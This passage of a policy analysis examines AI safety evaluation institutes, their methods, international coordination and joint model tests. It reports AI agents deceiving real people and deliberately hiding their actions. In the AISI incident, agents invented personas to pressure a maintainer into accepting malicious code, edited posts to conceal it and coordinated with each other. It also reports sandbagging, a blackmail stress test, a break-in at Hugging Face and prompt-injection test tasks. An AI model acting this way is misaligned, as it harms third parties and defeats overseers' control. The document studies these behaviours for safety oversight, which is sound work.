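Failure is much harder to interpret. Suppose a model breaks into a network in one run out of twenty on average. If testers run it 12 times, there is about a 54% chance (0.95¹²) that it fails every time and scores zero. An attacker who runs it 100 times has a better than 99% chance of getting in at least once, which would cost $5,000 at Zero Energy's price of $50 a run. This assumes that the runs are independent and that nobody notices the failures, though a real security team might. A model may also fail because the testers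 gave it too few tokens or poor tools, or because it held back.

The likelihood of harm also depends on more than a model's ability to cause it. Before GPT-6.2 Astra's ability leads to a real break-in, someone has to want to use it, get a version without working safeguards, find a target that resembles the simulation, and have enough time before the defenders notice. The Zero Energy test provides evidence about only one of these conditions. The probability of harm could be low for a closed model with good safeguards and much higher for an open model with the same score.

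If open models continued to trail closed ones by four to seven months, models that anyone can download would reach the level of Zero Energy by about the middle of 2027. This estimate is rough, for the reason AISI gave about the April jump, but it is more useful to a hospital's security staff than a score of 12 out of 12.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes a model's capability from its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. It also points out that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means only that the model did better on tests that somebody built. Propensity is harder to measure than capability because it depends on the situation, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

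### When the model can tell

A model often has the means to recognise a test. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which staff put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) on their own research platform. Although they had taken precautions to hide where it was, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

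A model that detects it is being tested might behave better than usual or deliberately score badly, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an exercise where one team played the deceiver. A model might also mistake real people for characters in a test.

Researchers disagree about how much staged tests of behaviour can show. In an Anthropic study, a model facing replacement could resort to blackmail. Lynch, one of the researchers, told Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the team had gradually closed off the model's other options until the harmful one was the best left. A critic could object that such a test reveals little about normal use. Lynch answered that the model could always have accepted being replaced, and a colleague, Evan Hubinger, said the team had been open that this was a stress test. The study showed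 that the behaviour was possible, but did not show how often it would occur in an ordinary office.

When AISI's trends report came out at the end of 2025, Greenberg reported that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, but this changed seven months later.

### Agents that acted against real people

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. Staff had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents open internet access.

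On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Reviewers soon found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source software project. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the activity had been going on since 25 July.

In its August account, the AI Security Institute said that one agent had invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer who maintained the project into accepting its code. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also wrote to real people and tried to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful programs. Another agent left public messages offering to work with agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts,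 and later agents found and used them.

AISI counted 19 such actions in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, and some later runs picked up what earlier ones had left behind. The nine Mythos 5 runs were therefore not independent, and they don't show that the model does this about a fifth of the time.

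AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of their sandbox. The volunteer refused the malicious code, and another person, suspicious of it, opened it only in a secure environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was careful.

The misbehavior had several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the intended scope. The instructions did not prohibit deceiving people or misusing the internet, because earlier models had not seemed to need such a rule. However, some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI cannot tell whether or when the main agent understood that the people were real.

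AISI had also had a warning. On 21 July, four days before the incident began, it published a study of cheating that described a model faced with an accidentally impossible task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The incident arose in nearly the same conditions, with a faulty task, a persistent model and an open internet connection. AISI had responded to the earlier case by strengthening its own systems, but this did not protect anyone else the agents could reach. By its own assessment, AISI had once judged the risk of open internet access acceptable and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

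AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before restarting them. The first was tighter control of internet access, which staff must now justify each time. AISI already had such controls in its other evaluations. The second was real-time monitoring that can block an action during a test. In July, general security monitoring had caught the agents only after the fact. The third was a review of how staff design tests and test environments. Staff must now assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the task can be solved by the intended route.

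On 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, the AI Security Institute announced that it had made these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its testing. It described this as the first phase of the work. In August, the institute had said it intended to have METR review the incident independently.

### Did the tester reduce the risk?

Staff found the incident because of an alert about network traffic, while they were comparing two ranges and not looking for deception. AISI is therefore being generous when it presents the incident as exactly the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover. The test also created the danger, because the models were not on sale in those configurations and nobody would otherwise have sent those messages to those people. Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* treats the episode as a sign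 that the safeguards around testing agents are lax, which is hard to dispute on the July evidence.

The known harm counts against AISI's added value, but it was small: some wasted time and worry for volunteers, and a clean-up with the code-hosting site GitHub. AISI risked greater harm, because malicious code in a popular project can reach everyone who uses it.

The benefit was what people learned. Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed break-ins by their own tools at around the same time, so the world would have found out anyway that agents could get out of hand. AISI added detailed evidence of an agent deceiving real people, which its staff had never seen before, and published it within about a week. AISI also had no product to promote, which mattered because, as Out-Law reports, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the power of the developers' tools.

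A permanent public tester may also be better placed than a one-off contractor to design a test based on an accident. On 28 September, AISI published a new evaluation that uses a simulation to test whether models carry out unauthorised attacks of this kind. It provides evidence about the same behaviour without exposing outsiders to it, though a model that recognises the simulation may act differently.

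The case for AISI would be stronger if a developer could name a later model that behaves better because of what happened in July. The September result is not encouraging, since GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. However, OpenAI may have done most of Astra's training before anyone knew about the incident.

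## Shared methods, standards and scientific reports

A testing method can last for years, whereas a test result starts to go out of date when the next model appears. Methods are therefore an especially useful public good, because one body pays to develop them and every later tester can benefit.

Shared methods also make results comparable. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt. An evaluator who allows one attempt per problem will report a score of about 30%. Another who allows five attempts and counts any success will report about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), if the attempts are independent. Both have measured the same ability correctly, but a minister comparing the two scores might think the model had improved a lot.

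Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, removes some of these differences. The evaluator chooses a set of tasks and a scoring rule. Inspect then sends the tasks to the model, handles errors and logs what happens. It includes many public benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. An evaluator can test a different model without changing the scoring.

Governments, companies and academics already use Inspect, as Beaumont reported. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance completed in July 2026 by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends such software to private evaluators. It gives Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as examples. Code written from scratch is more likely to contain mistakes and is harder for others to rerun. But two evaluators can both use Inspect and still allow a model different numbers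 of attempts, so they also need to agree on how to test.

### From a method to a legal requirement

Such an agreement can be more or less binding. A best-practice document gives advice about which methods to use. A standards organisation adopts a formal standard through its own procedure, usually by consensus, but most are also voluntary. Only a legal requirement allows a public authority to punish a company for ignoring it.

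Reporting uncertainty is one example. A model that answers 140 of 200 questions correctly scores 70%, but it would probably score slightly differently on another 200 questions of the same kind. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200)), so another model that scores 73% may be no better.

There are better methods than that formula. NIST tested generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical models that can account for some questions being harder than others. Using results from 22 frontier AI models on three common benchmarks, it found that these methods often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, but nobody is required to use them.

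Reporting uncertainty became best practice in 2026, when the Network's members agreed that it was critical and advised evaluators to publish standard errors or intervals with their results. The advice is not binding, though a well-informed client might object if an evaluator ignores it.

The advice would become a formal standard only if a body such as the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, adopted a text. The 2024 policy paper *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* found that such bodies had concentrated on terminology and, more recently, on risk management, and that standards for measuring and testing AI needed more work.

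European rules come closest to making uncertainty estimates a legal requirement. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal validity (the result is not an accident of how the test was run) and external validity (the result holds outside the test). A developer would struggle to demonstrate internal validity without estimating uncertainty. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it is a recognised way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. This gives developers in Europe a legal reason to estimate uncertainty, which is only good practice elsewhere.

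### What the Network agreed and left open

The Network's members published eight points of agreement in February 2026, two months after they met in San Diego. In AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check the quality of the results, and report each evaluation separately. They also wanted non-specialists to be able to follow the headline findings.

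Most of this would be uncontroversial in any laboratory, but two points are more specific to AI. Evaluators should decide whether they are measuring a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, since the two can differ greatly. They should also consider testing in several languages, because safeguards that work in English may fail in others.

The members left five questions open, and three of them drew papers from individual institutes by July, as the AI Security Institute reported after the Seoul meeting:

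| Open question in February 2026 | What a member proposed by July |
|---|---|
| What should evaluators do first when time and money are short? | France: decide which decision the work will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests |
| How much should they publish? | Canada: as much as possible about aims and methods, but not dangerous data or details of jailbreaks |
| How should they test whole AI systems, not just models? | Singapore: build realistic test environments and look at how a system reaches a result as well as the result |
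| Must a test rest on a "risk model", a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm? | No paper listed |
| How flexible should report templates be? | No paper listed |

Each of these papers is a proposal from a single institute, so the questions remain open. The question about risk models probably matters most. A score for hacking ability is hard to act on unless someone has worked out who could use the ability, against whom, and what might stop them. But if the members made a risk model compulsory, they would rule out a lot of ordinary benchmarking, which is meant to measure ability rather than danger.

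### The July guidance and its American source

The guidance the Network completed in July covers automated evaluations, in which software or another language model grades the answers. It is for private evaluators, including newcomers, who use existing tests. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model helps a novice, and tests of what a model tends to do unprompted. It also does not explain how to build a test or interpret the results. The guidance therefore does not cover most of AISI's best-known work, including its simulated networks.

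This is a reasonable start, because new evaluators will probably run automated tests first. But the ten members have agreed in detail only on the easier part of the subject, and they plan to work on agents next.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that adjusting prompts and settings on the same questions that produce the final score is among the most common and consequential mistakes. An evaluator who does this may choose settings that happen to suit those questions and so overestimate the model. The Network recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: a handful for exploration, 70–80% for adjusting the settings, and the remaining 20–30% kept unseen until the final run.

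This remedy makes the final score less precise. If an evaluator with 200 questions holds back a quarter of them, the final score rests on 50, and the margin of error around a score of 70% rises from about 6 percentage points to about 13. Running each question several times reduces the noise from a model's inconsistency but does not make up for having so few questions. With a small benchmark, an evaluator may therefore have to choose between a biased score and an imprecise one. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

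The Network also warns evaluators about using language models as graders, and wants them to compare a sample of the grades with human judgements. It adds that evaluators who automate grading may gradually shift towards testing abilities that a machine can easily score, rather than the ones they meant to measure.

Much of the Network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a CAISI draft on testing language models with benchmarks. Both documents cover how to choose a benchmark, run it and record the results, and the Network repeatedly refers readers to the American draft for more detail. The Network adds more specific advice for private evaluators, especially on "elicitation", which means getting a model to show what it can do. The American draft covers agents in more detail.

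CAISI set a deadline of 31 March 2026 for public comments on the draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Network still cited the initial draft in July, so its ten members based their shared advice partly on a text that one of them had not finished. The risk is small for advice, which the members can revise, but it would be larger for a formal standard.

The two institutes describe the purpose of this work very differently. AISI gives it as building trust and supporting the adoption of AI. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI lists its aims in the Network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. CAISI also calls the February consensus "preliminary" and notes how much of it reflects its own work. Governments can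 evidently agree on how to calculate a margin of error without sharing a reason for testing models. This is an advantage of working on methods, though it may also explain why the members have not settled the question about risk models.

The Network's guidance is not binding, even on the bodies that issue it. The Network recommends switching off non-essential internet access to stop models from cheating. In the same month, staff at AISI, which coordinates the Network, gave agents open internet access in the cyber test that led to the incident with the volunteer. The guidance does not cover tests of agents, but the incident is a reminder that evaluators have to apply good advice to their own tests.

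### Should institutes write formal standards?

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argues that government institutes should help write formal standards as well as give advice. The institutes have technical staff and a government's credibility, they already work with each other, and they can bring together companies and researchers in their own countries.

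The paper also identifies weaknesses in the existing process. ISO and IEC respond to proposals from their members rather than setting their own agenda. They work slowly and typically revise a standard every five years, although a committee can start sooner. They also earn money by charging for most of their standards, whereas a publicly funded institute can give its work away.

The difficulty is deciding which countries should take part. The paper compares three groups. The countries that signed the Seoul declaration could move quickly and have the expertise, but other countries would have little reason to regard the result as theirs. A group that also included China would have more legitimacy and might agree on matters such as plans for responding to incidents. The full ISO and IEC committee, with members such as Brazil, Egypt and India, would have the most legitimacy but would be slower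 and less expert.

So far, the Network has followed a version of the first option, but it has produced guidance rather than formal standards. Its members finished the guidance about seven months after the San Diego meeting. China is outside the Network, so the guidance lacks the wider legitimacy that, according to the paper, China's inclusion could bring. Individual members have clearer links to formal standards. CAISI has instructions to help industry develop voluntary standards, and the EU's AI Office oversees the European standards meant to support the AI Act.

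The Network may have benefited from not starting with a formal standard. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need such a rule. A committee that set a standard for testing agents in 2025 might well have made the same assumption, and the standard would normally come up for revision in 2030. But a regulator can't easily enforce guidance published in a blog post. Standards make the most sense for practices that are unlikely to change with the next model, such as keeping full logs and reporting uncertainty.

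### How the International AI Safety Report is written

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, turns results like these into a scientific assessment. Its second full edition came out in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and has final responsibility for it. More than 30 people write it, and outside specialists review the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

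The writers consider the comments but decide what to change, so governments cannot remove a sentence they object to. The writers also make no policy recommendations, which probably makes their independence easier for governments to accept. AISI provides part of the secretariat. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed the draft, which let them correct mistakes about their models but also press for less critical wording.

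The 2026 edition describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in real use. It also found that reliable safety testing had become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

Companies and governments base important decisions about releasing models partly on test results, but there is no established mechanism for checking, before a model is released, whether its developer is right to judge a risk acceptable.

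### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026, as Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre explains. The members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio and Maria Ressa of the Philippines co-chair the panel.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
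|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley Park summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members, but do not approve findings |
| Subject | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI, except military uses |
| Secretariat | AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute | UN technology office, with staff from two UN agencies |
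| Output | Yearly report, with shorter updates | Yearly report, with briefs on urgent topics |

The two bodies overlap, though the writers of the Safety Report narrowed their 2026 edition partly to complement the UN panel's broader work.

The UN panel has a stronger claim than the Safety Report to speak to the whole world, but not to the United States. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2. China and Russia voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States is also not among the countries listed as having advisers on the Safety Report, although American academics and companies took part. Neither the panel nor the report can count on the support of the US government, even though most of the leading developers are based in the United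 States.

Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, thinks the panel's success depends on a fragile balance between the needs of governments and scientists. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, and that institutions lose their authority when they fail to balance the two.

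In its preliminary report in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that countries had "no comparable evaluation standards". It said that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests themselves, and that government experts mostly receive the results that developers choose to share. This is probably true of most countries but too sweeping for Britain, where AISI runs its own tests. The panel also wants evaluators to test the deployed system, including its tools, users and surroundings, and not just the model. The Network had left this question partly open.

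The most recent publication of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is a September brief about an incident that summer. Agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers had warned that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel concluded that all three were present in the incident, outside a laboratory.

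The panel gave two interpretations of what had happened. The simpler one is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can give agents goals of their own, leading them to break safety instructions on purpose and hide what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it was not reassured by people having stopped the agents this time.

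### What a synthesis can add

These reports can add to the published work they draw on, because some conclusions emerge only from comparing many tests. If a single evaluator catches a model cheating, the test may be faulty, but if evaluators in several places report models that recognise tests and exploit loopholes, the problem is more likely to lie in the models or in testing as a whole. No single result could establish the evaluation gap that Bengio and colleagues describe.

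The reports are also more useful to governments that have no experts of their own to consult. British ministers can ask AISI, but the UN panel notes that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models at all. It cites a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in the main discussions about governing AI. Without a free and reasonably neutral summary, officials in these countries may have to rely on developers' press releases.

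A synthesis still cannot fix flaws in the evidence it reviews. If developers publish their reassuring results and withhold the worrying ones, even a careful review will understate the risks. It is also unclear what governments have decided differently because of either report. The panel found little evidence on whether existing tools for governing AI work in practice, and there is arguably little on whether scientific reports work either.

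Agreement among 40 experts can also weaken a finding. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. The panel traces harm mainly to design and deployment decisions in one passage, but Salvaggio thinks the definition undermines this and that policies relying on the definition will repeat the omission. The criticism is fair as applied to the definition, but it applies less to the September brief, which has OpenAI's name in its title.

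### Can the reports keep up?

The more common objection is that these reports are out of date when they appear. The 2026 Safety Report, published in February, covers evidence published before December 2025. Four months after that cut-off, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks become three to eight times as long in a year, so a reader who relied on the Safety Report in December 2026 could be badly wrong about what agents can do.

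Bengio, Clare and Prunkl conceded in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that no single annual report could keep pace with advances in AI, and introduced shorter "Key Updates" between editions. The UN panel's briefs serve the same purpose. The panel's next annual report is due to inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

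However, the reports' findings about the weaknesses of testing have lasted better than their figures for what models can do, which go out of date within months. In February, Bengio and colleagues warned that models were increasingly finding loopholes in evaluations. In July, AISI published its study of five models that had all tried to cheat. The February report's warnings about testing would have prepared an official well for the July findings, even though the report already underestimated models' hacking ability.

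The September brief shows that a panel of 40 can respond to an event within a few months. To publish that quickly, the panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version". The breach it assessed had become public, and the panel would have had nothing to assess if the companies involved had kept it quiet.

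## Coordination between national institutes

National institutes can coordinate by exchanging information. For example, an institute that has tested a model can warn another without publishing anything. Institutes can also agree on methods, test a model together, or divide the work so that each specialises. These forms of coordination place very different demands on the institutes.

| Activity | Trust | Security | Staff |
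|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information | Little for software and definitions, a lot for test results | Secure channels for sensitive results | A few people who understand what they receive |
| Agreeing on methods | Little, since the members publish the outcome | Almost none | Specialists with time to draft and argue |
| Testing together | Enough to share test materials and accept each other's scoring | Light for a public model, strict for an unreleased one | Engineers to run models and people to check the results |
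| Dividing the work | Enough to rely on results that nobody at home has checked | Protection for full results, including secret ones | Fewer in total, but real experts in each subject |

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggests that institutes could safely exchange evaluation software, definitions of an AI incident and lessons from setting themselves up. Test results are more useful, because an institute can learn from them about models it cannot access, but they are much harder to share. A developer may be less willing to let an institute test its model if other governments will see the results, and results on hacking or weapons affect national security. An institute may also withhold the techniques it used to get the best performance from a model, since others could use them to build a stronger one.

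The paper suggests sharing methods for the most sensitive tests only among countries that already share intelligence. Four of the Network's ten members (Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. If every pair of members needed its own agreement, the Network would need 45. A common secure channel would be simpler, and the paper cites the Financial Action Task Force, which helps national financial investigators exchange information securely.

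Of the ways institutes can coordinate, dividing the work requires the most trust. Japan, for example, might stop testing for biological dangers and rely on British results that it could not check. The Network's published agreements cover methods but do not assign subjects to particular institutes. Developers might also be unwilling to share their models with whichever institute governments assign. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, some developers said they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work.

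### How the Network works

Shortly before the Network's ten members first met in November 2024, Adan, Guest and Araujo described it as a gathering of separate bodies, with no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. They proposed a secretariat in which the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, would have permanent seats and other members would take turns.

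The Network made Britain its coordinator, a role the UK government describes as helping to shape the members' scientific work. Britain cannot instruct the other members, and a member that stays out of a joint test faces no penalty.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported that the members met in Vancouver after San Francisco. They then met in San Diego and Seoul. By the Vancouver meeting in 2025, their governments' approaches to AI were diverging. In *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025), the head of the South Korean institute said that the members had agreed to keep working together and that Britain would take over the leadership from the United States. Some members blocked a proposal to rename the Network, but they accepted a new name five months later.

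By late November 2026, the AI Security Institute had posted nothing about the Network on its blog since its July account of the Seoul meeting.

### Joint tests of agents

The Network has published three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. The next exercise, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran all the language tests and that each institute had people check the answers in its own language.

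In July 2025, the members tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

Singapore tested two unnamed models, a large closed one and a smaller open one, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to send money or private data to a stranger. The agents used simulated tools.

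The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller one about 23%. In the earlier language exercise, which used ordinary chat, the best pass rates were about 99%. However, an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent task or being unable to use its tools, so a harmless but clumsy agent would score badly. In English, the agent failed to carry out about 30% of innocent tasks. With 156 tasks, the margin of error around a score of 46% is about 8 percentage points either way, so small differences between languages may be due to chance.

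Two other language models graded the agents' work, and people checked the grades. The models' grades differed from the human ones on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and the language, usually because the models were too lenient. In one task, they classed a request to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one as innocent.

The automated graders disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute whose staff spoke none of these languages could easily have accepted the wrong grades. This is a good reason for institutes to test together, since ten governments can find native speakers much more easily than one can.

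### What differed between institutes

France repeated Singapore's test with a different model and a different prompt for the grader. The original prompt required the grader to judge whether each task was malicious, which the test's designers already knew. France removed that question and added one about whether the agent's tools had failed, which helps distinguish unsafe agents from incompetent ones.

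South Korea tested models of several sizes. Larger models generally passed more tasks, but one large model did worse than its smaller version in the fraud test. Seah and colleagues suggest that the grader may have mislabelled some results.

Annotators also judged the same behaviour differently. Some gave nearly every case a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked cases as impossible to assess. The annotators also disagreed about what counted as harm. For example, an agent that sends a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name may be leaking private data or doing its job.

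In the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 puzzles, with ten attempts at each. They started from the same baseline set-up, and then each changed different settings. One model solved 45 of the 79 easier puzzles on some attempts but not on others. Two institutes with identical set-ups could therefore report different scores if each tried every puzzle only once. Going from five attempts to ten barely reduced the uncertainty further.

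Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's results but not the other's. The second model had additional settings that limited its choice of words, which probably prevented the same decline. Institutes that want comparable results therefore also have to match settings they don't mean to study.

Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference. AISI later found that higher limits did change its measurements of agents, so institutes need to keep checking the settings they agreed on.

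### The joint test of Kimi K3

The clearest example since then of two institutes testing a model together is the assessment of Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart published their joint assessment on 23 July.

CAISI (2026) presents the tests as joint work and does not say which institute ran each one. The Last Ones, the simulated company network, came from AISI. The Decoder credits CAISI with the comparison of Chinese and American models over time. The institutes also used ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. It measures how far a model gets in exploiting each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser.

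| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws used to run any code on the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32, on average | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the American average on ExploitBench. The institutes tested the American models with safeguards switched off. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

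Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the best closed models. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the result shows that Kimi K3 can break into a weakly defended network but not how often it would succeed.

CAISI calls the assessment preliminary. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench. The AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to run the tests it had used on GLM-5.2 once Kimi K3's weights were public. Moonshot later published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, but AISI's blog listed no fuller test of Kimi K3 by late November.

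The joint assessment gave defenders some warning before anyone could download the model. It is less clear how much of this depended on the partnership, because CAISI had already assessed an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. NIST reports that this assessment covered hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. The British network and staff probably helped with Kimi K3, but CAISI could have published something useful without them.

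### Public and unreleased models

Institutes can test a model jointly more easily when its weights are public, because they have fewer secrets to protect. Each institute can run its own copy, compare results with the others and publish them. For example, AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that in October Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and planned to publish the weights. Any competent institute can check that claim once it has the weights.

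The developer of an unreleased model has to agree to let each institute test it. The institutes have to protect the company's plans and possibly details of how the model works, and they may have to finish before the company's launch date. If they find something dangerous, they have to decide which governments to tell before the developer has fixed it.

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to cooperate on joint testing, access to models, research and staff exchanges, according to the AI Security Institute. Later that year, they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. However, these were two close allies testing models from two American companies, which is much easier than getting ten governments and a reluctant developer to agree.

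### Did the United States withdraw?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, April 2026) argued that the United States had withdrawn from joint testing and that this made the Network's coordination "increasingly nominal". The strongest evidence for this is the July 2025 agent exercise, in which the other nine members took part without the United States.

However, the United States did not leave the Network. CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025 and contributed to the methods they published in February. The United States was still listed as a member in Seoul in July 2026. No American institute took part in the agent exercise, but it used CAISI's version of one of the hacking tests. The Kimi K3 assessment also shows the United States was still willing to work with another member to test a model, at least a Chinese one.

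Rost's argument is stronger as a criticism of the Network's joint testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) found no published joint exercise after July 2025. American absence may not be the only reason, since the other nine members have not published one either. Two institutes carried out the Kimi K3 assessment, and the institutes of Singapore and South Korea together tested how agents handle sensitive data in 12 routine tasks (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026). The two countries designed this test after a Network exercise showed that agents could mishandle such data even when nobody was attacking them.

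The whole Network continues to coordinate on methods, while the recent joint tests have involved pairs of members. Pairs can move faster and need fewer agreements, but the other members may get only the published results. A partnership between two countries also depends heavily on their relations. For example, a White House request to withhold models from AISI could limit what Britain and the United States test together.

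### Whether to include China

Chinese companies make some of the most capable open models, which people in every member country can download. The Network's institutes can test these models after release, but because China is outside the Network, they have no routine way to ask a Chinese institute what the developer found beforehand.

Adan, Guest and Araujo recognised that the United States and its allies might not want the Chinese government in the group, because shared information could help a rival build stronger models or disadvantage domestic companies. They proposed core, associate and observer members. University centres, research organisations and prominent individuals from China could join as associates or observers, take part in some working groups and receive only selected material.

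This proposal has become harder to carry out. CAISI now lists countering authoritarian influence among its aims in the Network, and China wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Other countries may eventually have to choose between two sets of testing methods, or pay to follow both.

The objections to including China are strong when it comes to sharing secret test results and unreleased models, but much weaker for methods, because the Network already publishes its guidance. Chinese experts could help improve that guidance without learning anything confidential. The two sides could also jointly test an open model, as long as each kept its most sensitive techniques to itself. Full membership would make these limits harder to maintain, so a place in one working group seems a better start.

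### Kenya's role and the case for an African institute

The argument over lower-income countries is partly about what members get to do after joining. Adan and colleagues examined every member's recorded role in the three joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada were the only members with no record of running a model in any exercise.

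Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks to the agent exercise, including phishing and impersonation, and checked results in Kiswahili. Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring system. Kenya therefore helped decide what the exercise tested, but the published record does not show that Kenya could repeat the test on a new model. Canada is a rich country and had a similar role, so money cannot fully explain Kenya's role. According to the paper, the reports may leave out some of the members' work, and Kenya or Canada may have chosen these roles.

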